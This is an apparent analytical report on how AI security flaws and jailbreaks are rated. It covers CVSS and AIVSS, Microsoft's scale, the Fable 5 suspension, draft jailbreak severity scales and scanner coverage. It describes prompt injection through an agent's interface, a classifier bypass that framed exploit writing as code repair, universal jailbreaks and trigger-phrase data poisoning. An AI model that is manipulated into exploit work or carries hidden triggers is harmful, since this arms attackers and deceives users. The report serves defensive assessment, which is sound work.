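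The same worked example shows that AIVSS inherits the difficulties of CVSS. An attacker types malicious instructions into an agent's public interface, and the instructions spread to internal systems. OWASP records "active" user interaction, although the scenario mentions no human except the attacker. Without user interaction, the CVSS score would apparently be 10.0 instead of 9.4, and the ten factors could not raise it further.

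### Scales without a common unit

Microsoft published its own severity scale for AI flaws in August 2023, using words instead of numbers. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) explains that the scale was meant to give outside researchers and the company's engineers a common framework for discussing reports.

Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker can do, according to a November 2024 copy of its severity classification. Stealing another user's data, or acting in that user's name, is "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything and "important" if the victim has to click. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue", gives it no severity and assesses it separately. Data poisoning is "critical" if the model's decisions or output reach other users, and "low" if they reach only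 the attacker. Microsoft treats extracting a system prompt as out of scope whatever the prompt contains, but VulnCheck gave a CVE identifier to such a flaw in OpsTree REMS.

This scale avoids some of CVSS's problems, since nobody has to decide whether scope has changed and a jailbreak doesn't get a misleading 0.0. But the scale itself doesn't distinguish a zero-click data theft that works every time from one that works one time in a thousand, although Microsoft says in general terms that it also considers ease of exploitation.

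Bounty programmes add their own scales. Bugcrowd sorts findings into priorities from P1, the most urgent, to P5. Intigriti, another bounty platform, recommends CVSS for many AI security findings but thinks that safety findings need scoring specific to each customer (Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*). That may well be sensible for deciding what to pay a finder, but it means that two customers could rate the same jailbreak differently without either making a mistake. Academics also keep proposing composite scores. *CORTEX* (2025) combines likelihood, impact, regulatory considerations, technical exposure and deployment context, then runs simulations to estimate rare, severe outcomes.

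Severity normalisation means putting ratings from different systems on one scale. Suppose a security officer has an "important" from Microsoft, a P2 from a bounty report and a CVSS score of 7.5. Treating all three as "high" could mislead, because Microsoft's rating partly depends on whether a user has to click something, and the bounty tier may partly reflect what the customer cares about. A conversion table would need evidence that flaws given one of these ratings usually get the other two.

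Tripwire's *Understanding Microsoft's CVSS v3.1 Ratings and Severity Scores* tried to map CVSS scores to Microsoft's general severity ratings. A first attempt, which matched the wording of each rating to an example flaw, put "critical" at 9.6 and above, "important" at 7.8 to 9.5, and "moderate" at 4.2 to 7.7. This conversion can badly understate the severity of an AI flaw. EchoLeak allowed zero-click data theft, which is "critical" on Microsoft's AI scale, but Microsoft's CVSS score of 9.3 converts to "important" and the NVD's 7.5 to "moderate".

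Tripwire then collected Microsoft's vulnerability data from 2017 onwards and compared the two kinds of rating, which was possible because Microsoft publishes both under the same CVE number. Nobody can pair the ratings this way for most jailbreaks, because the developer's rating is private, the bounty tier is in another company's files, and no shared identifier connects them. Without a registry, researchers therefore lack the data they need to work out how the scales relate, although a registry alone wouldn't supply the common unit.

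### How far raters agree

Most of the evidence on whether people agree on CVSS scores concerns ordinary software. In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to each rate four of eight flaws. The team focused on the attack vector, user interaction and scope metrics, which experts had told them caused disagreement. Participants disagreed most about scope. For each of the five flaws the team analysed, about 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed".

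Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people gave the answers its documentation supports. People who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. Nine months later, 59 participants rated two of their original flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. Because each person had two chances to change a rating, the share of individual ratings that changed was lower, at 43% (51 of 118). That is still a lot for people rating the same written description with the same tool.

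The participants were volunteers and the team chose difficult attributes, so the study probably overstates disagreement about a typical flaw. Professional organisations seem to do somewhat better. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) found 82.2% agreement between NIST's answers and Microsoft's, apparently 263 of 320 answers across 40 flaws. If disagreements fell at random, only about one flaw in five would have identical answers on all eight attributes. Disagreements probably cluster on the harder flaws, so the true share should be higher. EchoLeak, with six matching answers out of eight, is close to the average.

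There seems to be no comparable study of humans scoring AI flaws. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) collected 56 attacks on language models, eight each of seven types, and had three AI systems score them under CVSS and three other schemes. They averaged the answers for each attribute and checked the systems' reasoning themselves. They found that the scores varied little between attacks and concluded that many of the attributes, especially the rigid ones in CVSS, do not suit attacks of this kind.

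A score that is nearly the same for every attack would be little use for ranking them. But the study can't show that CVSS is at fault, since AI raters may give similar answers to any list of similar descriptions, and averaging removes some of the variation. As a check, the two researchers used their method to score nine CVEs and fully matched the published CVSS ratings for seven. Those CVEs dated from 2014 to 2019, so the models could have seen the published ratings in training.

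### Whether one number is worth having

Some critics think CVSS is a poor guide to risk even for ordinary software, in which case extending it to AI would repeat the mistake. Wunder and colleagues report that Spring and several colleagues argued in 2018 that companies misuse the base score as a measure of risk and that nobody had justified the formula empirically or theoretically. According to *Understanding CVSS v3.1*, experts sorted combinations of attributes into severity groups, and the consultancy Deloitte & Touche helped adjust the formula to reproduce their ratings, so its constants reflect only those judgments. The experts were thinking about conventional software, hardware and firmware, so there is no particular reason to expect the formula to rank prompt injections well.

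FIRST accepts part of this criticism. It says that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and that companies should also consider factors such as financial losses and threats to safety. A flaw can be severe but pose little risk to a company that doesn't use the product.

Supporters reply that a shared scale is mainly for communication. In Wunder and colleagues' study, 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful, and some particularly valued it for explaining severity to customers. For example, a bank told that a flaw in its AI assistant scores 9.3 will at least know to ask questions about it.

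But people use CVSS for more than communication. In the same survey, 59% said they used it to decide what to fix first. If an AI flaw scores 5.9 because an analyst interpreted randomness as complexity, people may fix it after flaws that matter less. OWASP warns AIVSS users not to average scores or read anything into small differences within a severity band, but the scores still have a decimal place, and many people will sort by them.

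The argument that scores help people communicate is stronger for the judgements behind a score than for the score itself. One participant in Wunder and colleagues' study liked the questions in CVSS but disliked the scoring. EchoLeak's record lists the answers behind both of its scores, so a customer who knows which systems Copilot can reach can decide which answer on scope applies. AIVSS, by contrast, requires only the final number and makes the inputs optional. Customers would learn more from a registry entry for an AI flaw if it always gave the attack's success rate, the tools the agent can reach and any action the victim must take for the attack to work, whatever the score.

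## Scoring jailbreaks after the Fable 5 dispute

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) can give a dangerous jailbreak a score of 0.0. In June 2026 the US government restricted an AI model because of a jailbreak that the model's developer considered minor. The two sides had no agreed scale for rating the jailbreak's severity, though developers have since drafted two candidates.

### The suspension

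Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* quoted a spokesperson as saying that without the safeguards Fable 5 would be "exceptionally strong at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company also said that hackers had tried and failed to bypass the safeguards before release.

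One of the main safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests and answers. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, and called these requests a "safety margin".

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that they did this by presenting a security exercise as ordinary code repair.

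The government learned of Amazon's report and put export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Three days later, about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to lift the controls. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that the controls disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model.

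On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Resilient Cyber says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, verified the 99% figure. Anthropic says only that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

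### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's staff found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried, at least eight, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded from this that the technique had only unlocked routine defensive work within the safety margin. It calls such a jailbreak "minor" and ranks it below universal jailbreaks and "narrow harmful" ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour.

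Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor "at most", but admitted it knew very little about the details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an alleged narrow jailbreak and say universal jailbreaks worry them more.

The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on harder targets that Amazon's researchers didn't try. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models, but the tests it describes all concern the vulnerabilities in the report.

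The bypass could also be a reasonable cause for alarm even if it did no harm. Fable 5 was safer than Mythos 5 only because of its safeguards, and a simple change of wording had defeated one of them within three days of release. An official might take this as a sign that there were worse bypasses still to be found. Resilient Cyber similarly describes the government as worried that people could jailbreak a frontier model into providing offensive capabilities.

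Anthropic would presumably answer that a breach of the safety margin shows little about the requests it most wants to block, which also face other layers of defence. FAR.AI's July tests, described earlier, partly support this answer. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers had found none for Fable 5 after spending about $14,200. But Fable 5 already had its new classifier by then, and the tests can miss universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although that model had done as well as Fable 5 in the tests.

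Part of the disagreement may have been about what to measure. Anthropic was assessing how much harm one technique could do, while the government may have been more interested in how far it could trust the safeguards. A severity score for the technique measures only its potential harm, not the reliability of the safeguards.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic outlined a way of scoring jailbreaks when it announced Fable 5's return, and published a fuller draft in early July. It is working on the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four axes, which Anthropic describes roughly as follows.

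| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
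| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is scored out of 4. If it is zero, the rater stops and records CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the rater adds the four scores, and the total determines the level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. CJS-1 to CJS-4 are called low, medium, high and critical, and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one before.

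Raters can use their judgement to raise this level but not to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, if nobody can block the technique soon, or if combining it with other known jailbreaks makes it much more dangerous.

The draft also separates skill at hacking, which affects capability gain, from skill at prompting, which affects ease of weaponization. If a jailbroken model produces 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can pick out the two real ones, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. Because the two are separate, a jailbreak could be very hard to use and still give experts valuable help.

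In two examples described by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic assigns CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a harmless SQL injection example that anyone could find in a tutorial.

These extremes are easy to rate. Choosing between a capability gain of 0 and 1 is harder, and it matters because the other three scores are ignored at 0 but count in full at 1. A technique that barely helps attackers could therefore still get a high total for being broad, easy and public. Anthropic's wording on this point shifted. Its June outline said that a jailbreak would score "low" for capability gain if weaker models could match it, which might mean 0 or 1.

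### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in late 2026. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to give developers a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards and see which ones need attention.

The framework has two categories, severity and likelihood, and four ratings from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the ratings in some detail:

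- **Capability gain.** A 0 means that the jailbreak offers no improvement on existing models and tools. A 3 means that the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could with no safeguards.
- **Capability scope.** A 0 means that the jailbreak works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it. A 3 means that it works in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware, without a redesign.
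- **Ease of deployment.** A 0 means that a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout. A 3 means that a novice can start an automated attack with little effort.
- **Ease of discovery.** A 0 means that finding the jailbreak takes a great deal of paid computing, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. A 3 means that anyone can look it up.

The first two ratings evidently belong to severity and the last two to likelihood. The severity and likelihood scores combine into a final rating from low to critical.

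The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other ratings. Suppose one jailbreak gives attackers a tiny advantage but is broad, easy and public, so its ratings are 1, 3, 3 and 3. Another removes all of a powerful model's safeguards but is still secret, so its ratings are 3, 3, 3 and 0. Adding the ratings would give the first a higher total, 10 to 9. The ceiling can prevent this, and the floor presumably stops a very powerful jailbreak from getting a low rating just because it is hard to find or use.

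"Floor" therefore means different things in the two drafts. In Anthropic's draft, it is the calculated total, which raters can raise but not lower. In the Forum's, it is one input that limits how far the others can move the result.

A rating of 0 means that developers should handle a jailbreak through their usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak can still be harmful. It is taking comments on the framework until 21 December and advises people not to rely on it before then.

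Both drafts differ most from earlier jailbreak scores in their use of capability gain. The bounty platform 0DIN, for example, has a formula that measures how widely and how well a jailbreak works. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this calculation:

- Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × quality of the output)

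In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on two of three subjects and produces output of 80% quality. It scores 6.95. By the same formula, a jailbreak that worked perfectly on every subject, but only on the most powerful of those ten models, would score 6.65. 0DIN's score is a sensible measure of how general a jailbreak is, but it can rank one that works on many weak models above one that works on the most dangerous model available.

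### Two jailbreaks on both scales

Amazon's bypass is one test of the drafts. For comparison, suppose an academic team finds a short text that removes all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The same text gets the model to find vulnerabilities that normally only top experts can find, and to write malware. A novice can make the text work on the first try. The team took months to find it and has told only Anthropic.

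The scores below are based on one reading of the published descriptions, and neither Anthropic nor the Forum has endorsed them. The scores also rely on Anthropic's finding that weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report.

| | Amazon's bypass | Invented jailbreak, secret | Invented jailbreak, posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's draft** | | | |
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 | 4 |
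| Breadth | Not scored | Highest | Highest |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Highest | Highest |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 | Highest |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably high or critical | CJS-4 |
| **The Forum's draft** | | | |
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rating | Lowest | Probably high or critical | Critical |

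The two drafts agree on all three cases. Tom's Hardware calls them strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic may have contributed to the Forum's version, though it found no confirmation. Scoring methods this similar will usually give the same results, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

Ratings on Anthropic's scale and the Forum's would differ more if a rater gave Amazon's bypass a capability gain of 1. That score is plausible, because Fable 5 might have found the same vulnerabilities faster than the weaker models or with fewer false alarms. On Anthropic's scale, the other three axes would then count in full, and the technique would score high on at least discoverability now that the press has described it. The Forum's ceiling should keep its rating down. A shared scale would therefore have to define how much better than existing tools a model must be to earn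 the first point.

The last two columns of the table differ only because somebody posted the jailbreak online. Counting public availability is a reasonable way to measure urgency, but it means that any public registry would make a jailbreak more severe by including its text in an entry. Leaving the text out would avoid this, but readers couldn't reproduce the score.

Keeping a jailbreak private also lowers its score. If the academic team tells only Anthropic, the discoverability score is 0 until someone else finds the text. Anthropic can't know whether someone has, so a low score partly reflects Anthropic's ignorance.

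### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, so a jailbreak's score can change even if the model and the prompt stay the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

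In February, before either scale existed, the Frontier Model Forum warned in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice.

A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix now, since blocking something that attackers can get elsewhere does little good. But it makes old scores hard to interpret. A record that said only "CJS-3" would be nearly useless a year later. It would need the date and a list of the tools and models the rater used for comparison. Someone would also have to rescore old entries, or customers would keep treating outdated jailbreaks as urgent.

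A more serious difficulty is that scores for capability gain can miss gradual progress. Suppose a developer releases a slightly more capable model every two months, and people jailbreak each one soon afterward. Each jailbreak gets a low score because it adds only a little to what attackers could already do with the previous model. After a year, attackers could have far more capable tools even though no single jailbreak scored highly.

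It is also unclear whether a jailbroken rival model should count as an existing tool. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline, which adds little because black-market services and models with fewer safeguards can already do it. Suppose public jailbreaks let attackers use either of two powerful models for the same dangerous task. Neither jailbreak adds anything the other doesn't already provide, so both could score zero. But if both developers fixed their models, attackers would lose the capability.

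One answer would be to exclude jailbroken models from the baseline, at least while their developers can still fix them. Open models such as Kimi K2.7 are different because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

### What the scales leave out and who writes them

Both drafts cover only cyber misuse. FAR.AI's tests also covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and a jailbreak limited to those threats would get no score. The chemical-weapon jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI would probably be scored only for its cyber uses, if it had any.

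The same four questions could work for other subjects, but the baseline would need different evidence. A rater can run a scanner on Log4Shell and see whether it finds the flaw. It is much harder to tell whether a model's instructions would help someone make a pathogen more than a textbook does, and nobody would want to test this by following the instructions.

Some jailbreaks fall outside Anthropic's scale for other reasons. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, because it publishes its system prompts. Its cyber classifiers also aren't meant to cover fraud and scams without a cyber element, though separate classifiers may block them.

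Neither scale gives much weight to where a company deploys the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a different kind of risk in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change live systems. OWASP's AIVSS tries to account for this difference by scoring the agent's tools and autonomy. The jailbreak scales mainly address misuse by outsiders, so leaving out deployment is defensible for a developer or government. A company deciding how to protect its own agent would need more information.

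Resilient Cyber also objects that companies would own and maintain a scale for rating their own models. It would prefer an independent group to run the scale, and it sees OWASP's AIVSS project as the natural choice. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, so he has an interest too. The Fable 5 dispute illustrates the conflict of interest. Anthropic argued during the dispute that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done, and it later published a scale that reduces the severity to zero when that is true. The criterion may still be right, but the resulting CJS-0 isn't independent confirmation that Anthropic was right.

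Outsiders would also struggle to check some scores. To give the Forum's top rating for capability gain, a rater has to compare the jailbroken model with a version without safeguards, which normally only the developer has. Anthropic's rule against lowering the final level makes it somewhat harder for a developer to play down its own problems, but a developer that wanted a low result could still start by scoring capability gain as 0.

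Developers know more than anyone about how their safeguards fail, and it would be hard to write a usable scale without them. Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, is helping to draft Anthropic's version. To check for bias, developers, government testers and independent researchers could separately rate the same set of jailbreaks. This would make it easy to see whether developers consistently gave jailbreaks of their own models lower scores than the other raters did.

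### Would a shared scale have changed the decision?

Anthropic argues that developers have no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks are most urgent, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. People in the Fable 5 dispute did argue about severity without a common measure, but this doesn't show that the lack of one caused the suspension.

A shared scale could have helped by establishing which test to run first. If people had already agreed to start by measuring capability gain, someone with Amazon's report could have tried the same tasks on other available models before the government acted. This would probably have taken days at most. If officials had accepted the results, they might have asked for a new classifier without restricting the model, and users might not have lost access to the model for 19 days.

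However, raters would still have needed evidence to apply the scale. Anthropic described its comparison with weaker models on 30 June, after reviewing the report with the government and others for more than two weeks. On 12 June, a rater without those results might have given the bypass a capability gain of 2 or 3, because Fable 5 shared its underlying model with what Anthropic called the strongest cybersecurity model in the world. A high score on a common scale could then have made the case for restrictions look stronger.

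Officials might also have accepted a low score and acted anyway. If they were worried that an easy bypass meant the safeguards were unreliable, a low score for that bypass would not have reassured them. They would have wanted evidence about how the safeguards performed against many different attacks, which is closer to what FAR.AI measured in July.

A severity level also doesn't determine what a government should do. The drafts could help officials agree that a jailbreak is CJS-3, but the officials would still have to decide whether CJS-3 justifies a warning, a deadline for a fix or export controls. Anthropic has said that in an extreme case, such as attackers using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banks, it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity. That commitment is about the developer's response, and most jailbreaks will be far less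 clear-cut.

The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had compared other models, trained a better classifier and let government researchers test it, but the timing doesn't show which of these steps, if any, persuaded officials. They may also have been swayed by protests from security experts or by considerations that never became public.

Some of Anthropic's other promises may matter as much as the scale. The company has offered designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and says it will notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. If government testers had already spent a few weeks trying to break Fable 5, they could have compared Amazon's report with their own results.

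## What scanners and automated prioritisation miss

A severity score is only useful to people who know they have the flaw. Large organisations usually find out from a scanner. Because the scanner reports more flaws than they can repair, they use other software to decide what to fix first. Both kinds of software rely heavily on CVE records.

### How a software scanner finds a flaw

A scanner starts with an inventory. It can log in to a machine and list the installed packages, or query a program over the network for its version number, as Tenable's scanner did with the Triton model server. It can also read a software bill of materials, a supplier's list of the components in a product.

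Each component then needs a name that matches the one in the vulnerability records. A Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) name gives the vendor, product and version. A package URL shows where programmers download a package. For example, `pkg:pypi/langflow@1.2.0` means version 1.2.0 of Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, from the main public collection of Python packages. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, National Vulnerability Database analysts attach CPE names to a record, along with conditions such as a particular operating system.

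The last step, comparing versions, can go wrong if the scanner's data are incomplete. One flaw in LangChain, a popular set of tools for building AI applications, has fixes in both 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. A scanner that had only the first number would treat version 1.2.4 as safe.

Mismatched names are another common problem. At the CVE Program's July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended putting package URLs in bills of materials and using them to look up flaws directly. This should work well for open-source AI packages. Package URLs can also identify a single revision of a model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but this doesn't help if no vulnerability record uses that URL.

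Scanners can miss AI flaws at any of these steps. If somebody posts a jailbreak on X, there is no record to match. If a company builds its own agent from a model, a long prompt and a few tools, the scanner can list the packages underneath, but the agent has no product name that anyone else would recognise. A hosted model often has no version number to compare. If the flaw is in a chatbot that staff use through a browser, the scanner will find only the browser.

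Some AI tools are also dangerous because of their settings. The security monitoring company Expel points out that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has no login by default (Expel). An up-to-date copy could therefore pass a version check even though anyone on the network can use it. Many scanners can also check settings, but someone has to write a separate test for each product.

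### Tools that inspect files and probe models

Two other kinds of scanner work without a CVE record. A model-file scanner reads a saved model without loading it and looks for instructions that would run commands. This check matters most for Python's pickle format, which Expel recommends replacing with safetensors, a format that can't carry code.

A file scanner can catch a malicious model that nobody has reported before. But it typically works from a list of suspicious functions, so it can miss an attack that uses an unlisted function and flag a harmless file that uses a listed one. It also can't find most data poisoning. Someone can train a model to write insecure code when a prompt includes a certain phrase, and the model will still contain only numbers that look like any other model's.

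Probing tools such as Garak test a running model instead. A second program, often called a judge, decides which of their attacks succeeded. This approach can find jailbreaks in a hosted model that a software scanner can't detect, but the results depend on the choice of attacks and on the judge.

Suppose 2% of attacks on a model succeed. One tool's judge labels all of these correctly but mislabels 5% of refusals as successes, so the tool reports a success rate of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%. Another tool sends the same prompts, but its judge mislabels only 1% of refusals, so it reports 3.0%. A customer might conclude that the model had become much safer between the two tests, or that the tools had found different flaws.

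Each tool also names its tests differently. Another tool could include nearly the same prompts as Garak's past-tense test under a general heading such as "rephrasing", and a file scanner might report only the name of a suspicious function. A security team can act on any of these results, but it can't easily merge them or look them up in the services that track which flaws attackers are using. The results therefore go into a second queue that somebody has to sort by hand.

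### Identifiers without detection

Expel reports that scanners covered only 44% of a group of CVEs in Claude, but the group contained just three. Expel was tracking 50 CVEs associated with Claude. It picked the three with the strongest signs of exploitation and checked whether three scanner companies (Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7) had published a detection for each. That makes nine combinations of CVE and scanner, so 44% must mean that four of the nine had a detection.

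All three flaws were in Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. Each had an identifier and a fixed version, so the scanner companies had what they needed to write an ordinary detection rule. The results show that an identifier doesn't guarantee detection, but nine combinations are too few to estimate reliably how often detection fails.

The true coverage could be higher. Qualys rarely publishes its detection numbers, and Expel counted only one family of AI rules for Tenable, whose web, cloud and container products also cover AI flaws. But Expel checked whether a rule existed, not whether it worked. A rule for Claude Code, for example, can't detect flaws on a developer's laptop that the scanner never inspects.

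Expel did the same for nine other AI tools. Its table implies that the scanners covered 62 of 99 combinations, or 63%, close to Expel's overall figure of 60%. Splitting the 33 flaws by whether they were on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities gives a more interesting result.

| Flaws in Expel's sample | Combinations with a published detection | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 on the exploited list | 25 of 27 | 93% |
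| 24 others | 37 of 72 | 51% |

(Expel's text gives slightly different percentages for two of the tools, but using them would hardly change the comparison.)

Expel's explanation is that scanner companies hurry to cover the flaws that get attention. This is plausible, but six of the nine listed flaws are also in software that is easier to check than a command-line tool on a laptop. They are in Langflow, which usually runs as a server that a scanner can reach over a network.

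Expel's other headline figure, that 4.2% of AI CVEs show evidence of exploitation, deserves less weight. It seems to come from dividing the 33 flaws by the roughly 770 CVEs that Expel tracks for the ten tools. But Expel listed three flaws for each of nine tools and six for Langflow, so the 33 partly reflects how many flaws it chose to write about. Expel also counted public demonstrations as evidence of exploitation, though a demonstration doesn't show that attackers have used the flaw.

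### What the NVD now leaves out

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE, which created a further problem for scanners that rely on its National Vulnerability Database for product names. According to NIST's notice, its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but were still falling behind. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that the team's ability to keep up "is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026)).

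NIST now gives priority to three groups:

- CVEs on the government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which it aims to enrich within one business day of their listing
- CVEs in software that the federal government uses
- CVEs in "critical software", as a presidential order, Executive Order 14028, defines it

The database still lists everything else, but NIST hasn't scheduled those records for enrichment. NIST also moved its whole backlog from before March 2026 into the unscheduled group. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and its staff will do so as resources allow.

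None of the three groups is about AI, so most AI frameworks may seem to fall outside them. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists categories of critical software, starting with identity systems, operating systems, hypervisors and containers, which don't obviously include a library for building chatbots.

But those categories are defined broadly. Software can count as critical if it has direct or privileged access to computing or networking resources, or if it is designed to control access to data. A model server such as Triton, or an agent that runs commands on a server, could well qualify, though a small library that formats prompts probably wouldn't. The second group, which covers any software the government uses, could also include many AI packages, but NIST's analysts would have to know that an agency was using them.

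The criteria alone therefore don't show that AI frameworks are mostly excluded, though they may be in practice if NIST reads the definition narrowly. One could check by counting how many AI-related CVEs published since April are unscheduled.

A CVE record without enrichment can still be useful. NVIDIA's record for the Triton bug listed the affected versions before NIST's analysts worked on it, and scanner companies can write rules from a supplier's bulletin. The change does most harm when the original record has little detail and the scanner has no other source. It also means that a flaw in an obscure AI tool is most likely to get a standard product name quickly if attackers start using it.

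### Predicting and recording exploitation

If a scanner found 5,000 flaws across a company's machines, sorting them by CVSS score would leave hundreds near the top, so security teams usually add information about what attackers are doing. Ray Carney of Tenable told the CVE Program's forum that a CVE record shows that a vulnerability exists but not whether it should be fixed first.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a particular CVE in the next 30 days. Expel gives scores of 30.23%, 22.97% and 0.97% for its three Claude Code flaws. If these estimates are accurate and the events are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one of the flaws somewhere in the world within a month is 1 − 0.6977 × 0.7703 × 0.9903, or about 47%. Any one company's chance of being attacked this way is much smaller.

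EPSS does not score flaws that lack a CVE identifier, and it may underrate some AI flaws that have one. It learns from past exploitation that somebody noticed, and emails containing prompt injections are hard to distinguish from other emails using the sensors that detect ordinary attacks.

The other main source is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which CISA maintains. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three tests for adding a flaw. The flaw must have a CVE identifier, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there must be a clear action for the affected organisation to take, such as installing an update. Failed attacks, even those against a decoy machine, count as exploitation, but scanning, research and published demonstrations don't.

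EPSS scores and KEV listings don't always match. CVE-2026-9198, a Langflow flaw that lets attackers run code, has been in KEV since 5 August 2026, but Expel lists its EPSS score as 17%. CVE-2025-59528, a similar flaw in the agent-building tool Flowise, has a score of 90% but isn't among the AI-related KEV entries that Expel found.

Expel counted eleven of those entries by late August 2026, ten of them added since March. Six are in Langflow and two are in LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to models from many suppliers. Ray, which spreads AI computing across machines, and MLflow, which tracks models, have one each. The last is malicious code in Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that counts as AI-related only under a broad definition. All eleven are in conventional software, and none is a jailbreak or a poisoned model.

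A jailbreak normally has no CVE identifier, so it can't enter the KEV catalogue however many people use it. Its absence therefore doesn't show that attackers ignore models, though they may well prefer Langflow, since taking over a server is more useful than making a chatbot misbehave. The reported Morse code attack on a trading bot exploited an AI system in the ordinary sense of "exploited", but KEV could record the method only if somebody first assigned it a CVE identifier.

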